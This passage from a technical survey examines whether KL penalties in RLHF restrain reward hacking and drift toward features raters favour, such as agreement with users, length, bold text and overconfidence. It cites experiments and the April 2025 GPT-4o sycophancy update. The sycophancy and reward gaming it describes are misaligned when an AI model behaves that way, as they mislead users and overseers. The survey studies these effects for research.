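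Bias also grows less when the favoured feature starts out rare. If the feature appears in 1% of answers and earns the same bonus of 0.2, its share rises by 6 percentage points at β = 0.1 and by 0.2 points at β = 1, so multiplying β by 10 cuts the drift by a factor of 27. A strong penalty protects best against habits that the reference policy rarely shows, but it also suppresses rare skills.

A KL penalty can also help if the reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar answers, which was one reason Ziegler and colleagues used it. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), staying near the reward model's training data prevents extreme overoptimisation. But staying near that data does not avoid the raters' bias toward agreement, because the data already contains it.

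*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a more general condition for when a KL penalty helps in training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the original model's mix of accepted answers, so it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, training was making the wrongly accepted answers rarer. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

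### The penalty as early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, includes an early test of the KL penalty. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters and supplied the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer with the higher score. In the penalty test, the policy and the learned reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, and only the KL coefficient varied.

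Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the true reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and all the runs followed the same curve, with or without a penalty. If the penalty had steered the policy toward real quality, the penalised runs would have had a higher true reward at the same KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies scored higher on the learned reward with no measurable gain in true reward. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

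The shape of the curve shows where the constant-ratio model falls short. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward in reinforcement learning followed

d · (a − k · ln d)

where a and k are constants fitted to the data. In the constant-ratio model, quality rises in proportion to d, as the first term does. The second term bends the curve downward, so the balance between quality and error gets worse as the policy moves further.

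They also derive a version of the constant ratio for a learned reward that equals true reward plus independent normal error. Any gain in learned reward is then split between true reward and error in proportion to their variances. In the example with c = 0.2, quality has a variance of 1 and the bias term 0.04, so about 96% of any gain in reward is quality, at every β. If all errors behaved this way, true reward could never fall as learned reward rose. It did fall in their experiments, so they conclude that other kinds of error must also be present.

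As in the other experiments with simulated raters, any bias in the rater itself would have counted as quality.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a later experiment with language models as judges. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no KL penalty and with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They used a stronger judge with 120 billion parameters as the standard. By that standard, the policies exploited the weaker judge in similar ways at every coefficient.

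Some results are more favourable to the penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary KL-penalised training with an objective that rewards variety but has no reference policy. Without a reference policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimised severely, even with very tight limits on each PPO update. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model remained stable. These results are good evidence that a penalty prevents runaway drift, but weaker evidence about the balance between quality and bias, because the stable policies also changed less during training.

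How a developer applies the penalty can also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested *reference resets*, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference policy. If every round of training between resets reaches its optimum, i rounds with a coefficient of β lead to the same policy as one round with β/i. In practice, resets did better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise text, more training steps between resets gave higher true reward at a given KL divergence. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate.

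Resets therefore seem to reduce errors that depend on the route the policy takes. They would not remove a bias that raters share, because the bonus for it applies in every round. In the running example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would raise agreement from 10% to 45%, the same increase as one round at β = 0.1.

### Small budgets and simple features

The formulas assume that training reaches the optimal policy, where quality and bias have each moved as far as the reward justifies. But a neural network may learn to write longer answers well before it learns to write better ones. Suppose training has completed 90% of the feature's shift but only 20% of the quality shift. In the example with c = 0.2, the feature has then moved 0.9 units for each unit of quality, instead of 0.2. If a tight KL limit stops training there, nearly half of the total shift is in style, compared with a sixth at the optimum.

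*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* contains some evidence of this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL budget grew, the models' win rate first rose and then fell. Models with large budgets often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

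To measure reliance on length, they compared the length of each trained model's answers with log(π/π_ref), which DPO treats as an answer's reward. They calculated R², the share of the variation in this reward that a linear fit on length explains. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was smaller. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features.

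Length can explain most of a very small change, so a high R² does not mean that answers became much longer. Some of the relationship may also come from the measure itself, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens and longer answers have more terms. The result therefore suggests that a small budget can worsen the balance between style and quality, but not that it increases the total drift toward length.

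Models trained with a length penalty also overoptimised, although the penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate. At small KL budgets, they did worse than models trained without the penalty.

The effect of model size may be specific to methods like DPO, where one network both learns the preferences and writes the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a separate reward model and found almost the same gap between learned and true reward for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The errors of a separate reward model do not depend on the size of the policy.

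### When raters prefer typical text

For agreement in the running example, the reference policy resists the raters' lean, because only 10% of its answers agree. If raters instead favour familiar, predictable text, they are rewarding what the reference policy already does most often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They write the learned reward as

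r(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r is now the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, training raises the reference policy's probabilities to a power greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones nearly disappear. The paper illustrates this with a model that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row.

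The KL penalty contributes to this result because part of it has the same form as the raters' bias. Subtracting β times the KL divergence adds β times the policy's entropy, which rewards variety, and β times the average of log π_ref, which rewards typical text. Combined with the raters' bias, the second term gives typical text a total weight of α + β, while variety has a weight of β. The ratio of these weights is the exponent 1 + α/β.

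A larger β still brings the exponent closer to 1, so a stronger penalty reduces the sharpening. But it also weakens the effect of real usefulness, which depends on r/β. Slocum and colleagues' method weights the two parts of the penalty separately. Setting the weight on variety to α + β and leaving the weight on typical text at β makes the exponent exactly 1. This also weakens the effect of usefulness, because the policy then depends on r/(α + β) instead of r/β.

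To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 when a Llama model measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with a GLM model. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to between 0.46 and 0.49.

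These values cannot go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

The effect may still be large, because whole answers can differ greatly in likelihood. By the Llama model's estimate, if one answer is one standard deviation more typical than the other, raters find it more helpful at odds of 1.42 to 1. In Bradley–Terry units that is a bonus of 0.35, compared with 0.2 for agreement in the running example. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the more typical answer's odds by about 33.

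Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects a sensible preference. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model used to measure typicality. Some of the preference labels in those datasets came from GPT-4 rather than people.

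More preference data would not remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. The paper also notes that some models give more varied answers than the human text they are meant to match.

### A penalty on the feature itself

If the developer knows which feature the raters favour, a more direct remedy is to change the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward in general, since a tighter KL limit still leaves the policy maximising the wrong objective. In the model with normal distributions, subtracting λb from the reward changes the feature's shift to

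(c − λ)σ_b²/β

and leaves the quality shift at σ_q²/β. Setting λ = c removes the drift at every value of β without giving up any quality.

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this kind for agreement with users' false beliefs. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimal policy, among those that agree no more often than the reference policy does. The solution is to train on the corrected reward

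r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The correction applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the model can still agree with users who are right. In terms of the KL coefficient β, the formula for λ is

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and non-agreeing answers. In the running example, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and λ is 0.2, which equals the bonus that the raters' lean created. The correction cancels this bonus, so agreement stays at 10%. The correction does not change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers, or of any two non-agreeing ones, so training can still favour the better answers within each group.

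When agreeing answers vary in quality, λ can differ greatly from the average reward gap. In the earlier case where a tenth of the agreeing answers are very poor, training at β = 0.1 raises agreement to 85% even though the average gap is slightly negative. The formula gives a λ of about 0.39 to correct this. A developer who changes β also has to recalculate λ.

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. They did not test their correction in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

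Both versions depend on a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a simple probe on the model's internal activations. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a detector may not reliably distinguish a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. The policy can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

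Suppose the detector in the running example misses a fifth of agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the user's view only subtly. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the answers it catches gain nothing from agreeing, but the ones it misses keep their full bonus. Agreement then rises from 10% to 20%, but the detector misses about two thirds of it, so the measured rate falls from 8% to 7%.

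## How far penalised models have moved toward favoured features

Length is the best-documented case of drift because measuring it only takes a token count, while measuring agreement takes a detector. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of the KL penalty in *A Long Way to Go*, tripling the coefficient and measuring how much longer the answers still became.

### Tripling the KL coefficient

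They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange and counts the answer with more upvotes as the better one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the worse one, with no raters involved. In all three datasets, the preferred answer is somewhat more often the longer one.

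| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Reward gain, coefficient 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Reward gain, coefficient 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Share of gain not due to length, coefficient 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
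| Share of gain not due to length, coefficient 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

To estimate how much of the gain was not due to length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The total reward gains in this separate analysis were somewhat different. On WebGPT, for example, they were 0.82 and 0.20 instead of 0.70 and 0.39. Small differences between the shares therefore mean little.

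On WebGPT, the stronger KL penalty limited the drift toward longer answers. Answers grew by 20 tokens instead of 130, and length accounted for less of the gain. But the policy improved little in other ways. The gain not due to length was 0.02 with the weaker penalty and 0.03 with the stronger one.

On RLCD, the stronger penalty cut the reward gain by about a quarter but did not shorten the answers. The share of the gain not due to length also fell. Stack is harder to interpret because answers could not run past about 256 tokens. They started close to that limit, and an average of 257 means nearly all of them reached it. The WebGPT average of 230 is also close to the limit, so the drift there might have been larger without the limit.

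In the model with normal distributions, tripling β cuts every shift to a third. In these experiments, the increase in length fell to 15% of its earlier size on WebGPT and 87% on Stack, but rose to 109% on RLCD. The mismatch may be partly because training lasted only 150 to 200 steps, which probably left the policies short of the optimum. Singhal and colleagues could not test a much stronger penalty because training did not converge with larger coefficients.

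Simulated raters built from OpenAI models also judged the answers worse under the stronger penalty. They preferred the policy with the higher coefficient to the one with the lower coefficient 43–45% of the time, and preferred the model from before PPO to that same lower-coefficient policy 37–42% of the time. By this measure, the stronger penalty removed more than half of the improvement from training. On WebGPT, leaving overlong answers out of training shortened the average to 127 tokens with less loss of quality (a 48% win rate), but the same method failed on the other two datasets.

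### A reward for length alone

Longer answers may contain more information, so an increase in length is not necessarily a bias. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement length could explain by replacing the learned reward with

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). This reward contains no information about quality. They also tried picking the longest of eight answers from the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against that model, with the average length in brackets.

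| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the one learned from preferences. A liking for long answers among the simulated raters cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on length alone won 56% of the time with 118 tokens.

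These results are also some of the best evidence for the KL penalty. Without it, the length-only policy did worse on all three datasets, and its answers were much longer on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, to which the reference policy assigns low probability, so the policy lengthens its answers by adding description instead. The penalty therefore seems to affect how a policy lengthens its answers, as well as how much longer they become.

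### How a small lean in the labels came to dominate the reward

The WebGPT labels favour the longer answer by log-odds of 0.23, close to the 0.2 lean toward agreement in the running example. The reward model trained on them depended heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. It predicted 61.5% of held-out choices correctly, only about 6 points more than always picking the longer answer would.

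To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap on each training pair over several epochs. Most gaps stayed close to zero. When the reward model did become confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of the pairs it got confidently wrong. They suggest that a reward model relies on length when it cannot learn anything clearer from most of its data. If so, label noise could increase this reliance by making quality harder to learn, which would fit Wu's results with swapped labels.

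They then removed training pairs until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often at each size of length difference. The results varied widely:

- On Stack, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened answers from 203 to 148 tokens, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
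- On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens.

The Stack result is good evidence that PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. Results with a reward model trained on harmlessness labels support this too. PPO against that model did not make answers longer, and the model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are short and harmless.

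Singhal and colleagues trained models that are small by current standards using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA could itself limit how far a policy moves. Their simulated raters may also favour length, which would make the longer answers look better than people would judge them to be.

### Bold text and lists

Formatting allows a cleaner test than length, because a researcher can remove bold type or list markers from an answer without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built, for each kind of formatting, 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the version with bold text won 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

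They also used pairs of this kind to create a bias. They started with a public preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, removed every example containing bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. This model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. Adding list examples equal to 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the share from 57.5% to 88%.

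A few hundred labels can therefore create a strong preference, but in these pairs the two answers differed only in formatting, and the formatted one always won. Random flips would hardly have hidden this pattern, since at a flip rate of 0.2, about 80 of every 100 added pairs would still have favoured the list.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model with both biases. This reward model scored bold text higher in 83% of test pairs and lists higher in 80%. In one version, DPO ran for a single round on 60,000 prompts. In another, it ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with the current policy generating new answers each round.

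| Model | KL coefficient | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 0.1 | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 0.1 | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 0.01 at the start | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

One round of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and three rounds multiplied them by about 99. After the first of the three rounds, the policy was about as biased as the one trained on all 60,000 prompts in a single round, so repetition seems to matter more than the amount of data. Each round also reset the reference policy, so three rounds with a KL coefficient of 0.1 could have allowed as much movement as one round with a coefficient of about 0.033.

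The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose along with the amount of formatting. The benchmark adjusts for length, but its judge is a version of GPT-4, which tends to rate formatted answers higher, so some of the improvement may come from the same bias. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose scoring depends much less on a judge's preferences, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with three rounds of DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

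Best-of-n selection without any training had a smaller effect. It raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% in a chat model that already used bold often, in line with Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n test for agreement. The chat model also used more bold text and more lists after DPO with the reward model that had seen neither in training, so some of the drift must come from other features that tend to accompany formatting.

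### When removing one bias strengthens another

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also reduced the bias in the reward model itself, by training it with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and then using only the quality output. The share of test pairs in which it preferred bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss on RewardBench. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward, so they could not find out whether the policy would exploit something else instead.

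Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test for length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.02, and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs for each value of λ and measured confidence by how sure the model claimed to be of its answers.

| Measure | No length penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest length penalty (λ = 8) |
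|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty worked as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change significantly, and neither did how often it gave in to users. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Ordinary training with a low KL coefficient therefore does not always increase confidence, but the same coefficient did not prevent the length penalty's side effects.

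Lamparth and colleagues explain the change by a correlation between features. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and reward models score an answer without hedges as more confident. In the model with normal distributions, removing a length bonus of size g shifts any other feature by

−g · (covariance of that feature with length) / β

where the covariance is the one under the reference policy. Suppose that confidence and length both have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.3. Removing a bonus of 0.2 at β = 0.1 then raises confidence by 0.6 standard deviations. At β = 1 it raises confidence by only 0.06.

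Correlation may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. A small model that uses fewer words also has less room to work out an answer, and the experiment does not separate this effect from overconfidence.

Agreement may be linked to length as well. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who asked whether they had behaved badly, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore make endorsement more common, although the GRPO experiment found no such effect. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward biases, and none of the publications reported enough about other features to rule out this kind of substitution.

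### Agreement before and after preference training

Many studies of sycophancy compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its released version. This mixes the effects of preference training with those of the supervised fine-tuning that comes before it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages by testing 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including two families whose developers publish the model after each stage.

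Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. The released models changed more than half of their lowest-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

Preference training did not consistently cause this change. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most likely to back down after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO made it less likely. In the OLMo 2 family, the model became more likely to back down after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and again by the final release. The formulas allow either direction, depending on which way the preference data lean. Yao and colleagues did not measure this for either family, so it is unclear whether it explains the difference.

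They also found that post-training (all training after the base model) makes models much more confident in their answers. The log-odds lead of a model's first choice over its second grew by a factor of two to twenty. Released models gave their chosen option a median probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. These figures measure the probabilities a model assigns, not the tone of its writing, so they relate only indirectly to raters' preference for a confident tone.

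Greater certainty can hide sycophancy, because a suggestion can shift a confident model toward a wrong answer without changing the answer it gives. If a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 toward a wrong answer, a model whose right answer leads by 1 will switch, but one whose right answer leads by 5 will not. In the experiments, released models often switched less than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, even though they gave it no less weight. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when it came first.

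The tests measured only which letter the model chose and included only one objection from the user. Results could differ in longer conversations or with models that reason before answering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of drift in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

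The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer.

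In the two-feature model, this could happen without any change in the KL penalty. Halving the weight on quality doubles the ratio of the feature's shift to the quality shift. If a new signal also doubled the lean toward the feature, the ratio would quadruple.

OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its checks relied on similar preferences. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. It has since said that it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

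OpenAI published neither the KL coefficient nor a measurement of how much the model changed, so it is unclear how much a KL penalty restrained the drift toward agreement. The episode does show that such drift can reach a widely used product.

### The cases compared

| Study | Feature | Lean in the labels | KL coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Length, WebGPT | Longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs | 0.04 | 100 to 230 tokens |
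| | | | 0.12 | 100 to 120 tokens |
| | Length, Stack | 59.6% | 0.04 | 203 to 257 tokens |
| | | | 0.12 | 203 to 250 tokens |
| | Length, RLCD | 63.1% | 0.04 | 59 to 94 tokens |
| | | | 0.12 | 59 to 97 tokens |
| Zhang, Xiong and colleagues | Bold text | Bold version always preferred in added pairs (0.7% of data) | 0.1, one round of DPO | 0.4% to 4.2% of answers |
| | | | 0.1, three rounds of DPO | 0.4% to 26.9% |
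| | | | 0.01 at the start, PPO | 0.4% to 22.7% |
| | Lists | List version always preferred in added pairs (1.4% of data) | 0.1, one round of DPO | 27.0% to 44.8% of answers |
| | | | 0.1, three rounds of DPO | 27.0% to 55.6% |
| | | | 0.01 at the start, PPO | 27.0% to 46.9% |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Stated confidence, with a length penalty | Not measured | 0.02 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Yao and colleagues | Backing down from correct answers | Not measured | Not given | Less after DPO in Tülu 3, more in OLMo 2 |
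| OpenAI | Sycophancy | Not published | Not published | Noticeable, but no figure |

The coefficients are not directly comparable across rows, because the studies used different algorithms and reward scales.

The experiments on bold text and lists come closest to separating a bias from a genuine preference for better answers, because the added pairs differed only in formatting. However, some of the drift came from the rest of the data, and all the added pairs favoured the formatted answer. The lean in the WebGPT labels is more realistic in size, but people may have chosen the longer answers because they were more informative. Balancing the Stack data removed the preference for length from the labels, and the resulting shorter answers did better with the simulated raters, so much of the extra length in that dataset probably didn't improve the answers.

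Lamparth and colleagues isolated the effect of a length penalty, and Yao and colleagues isolated the stage of training at which behaviour changed, but neither traced the change to a measured rater bias. OpenAI changed several things at once. None of these studies tested the dispute directly. A direct test would start with answers of equal quality and a known rater preference of about 55 to 45, then vary the flip rate and the KL coefficient separately.
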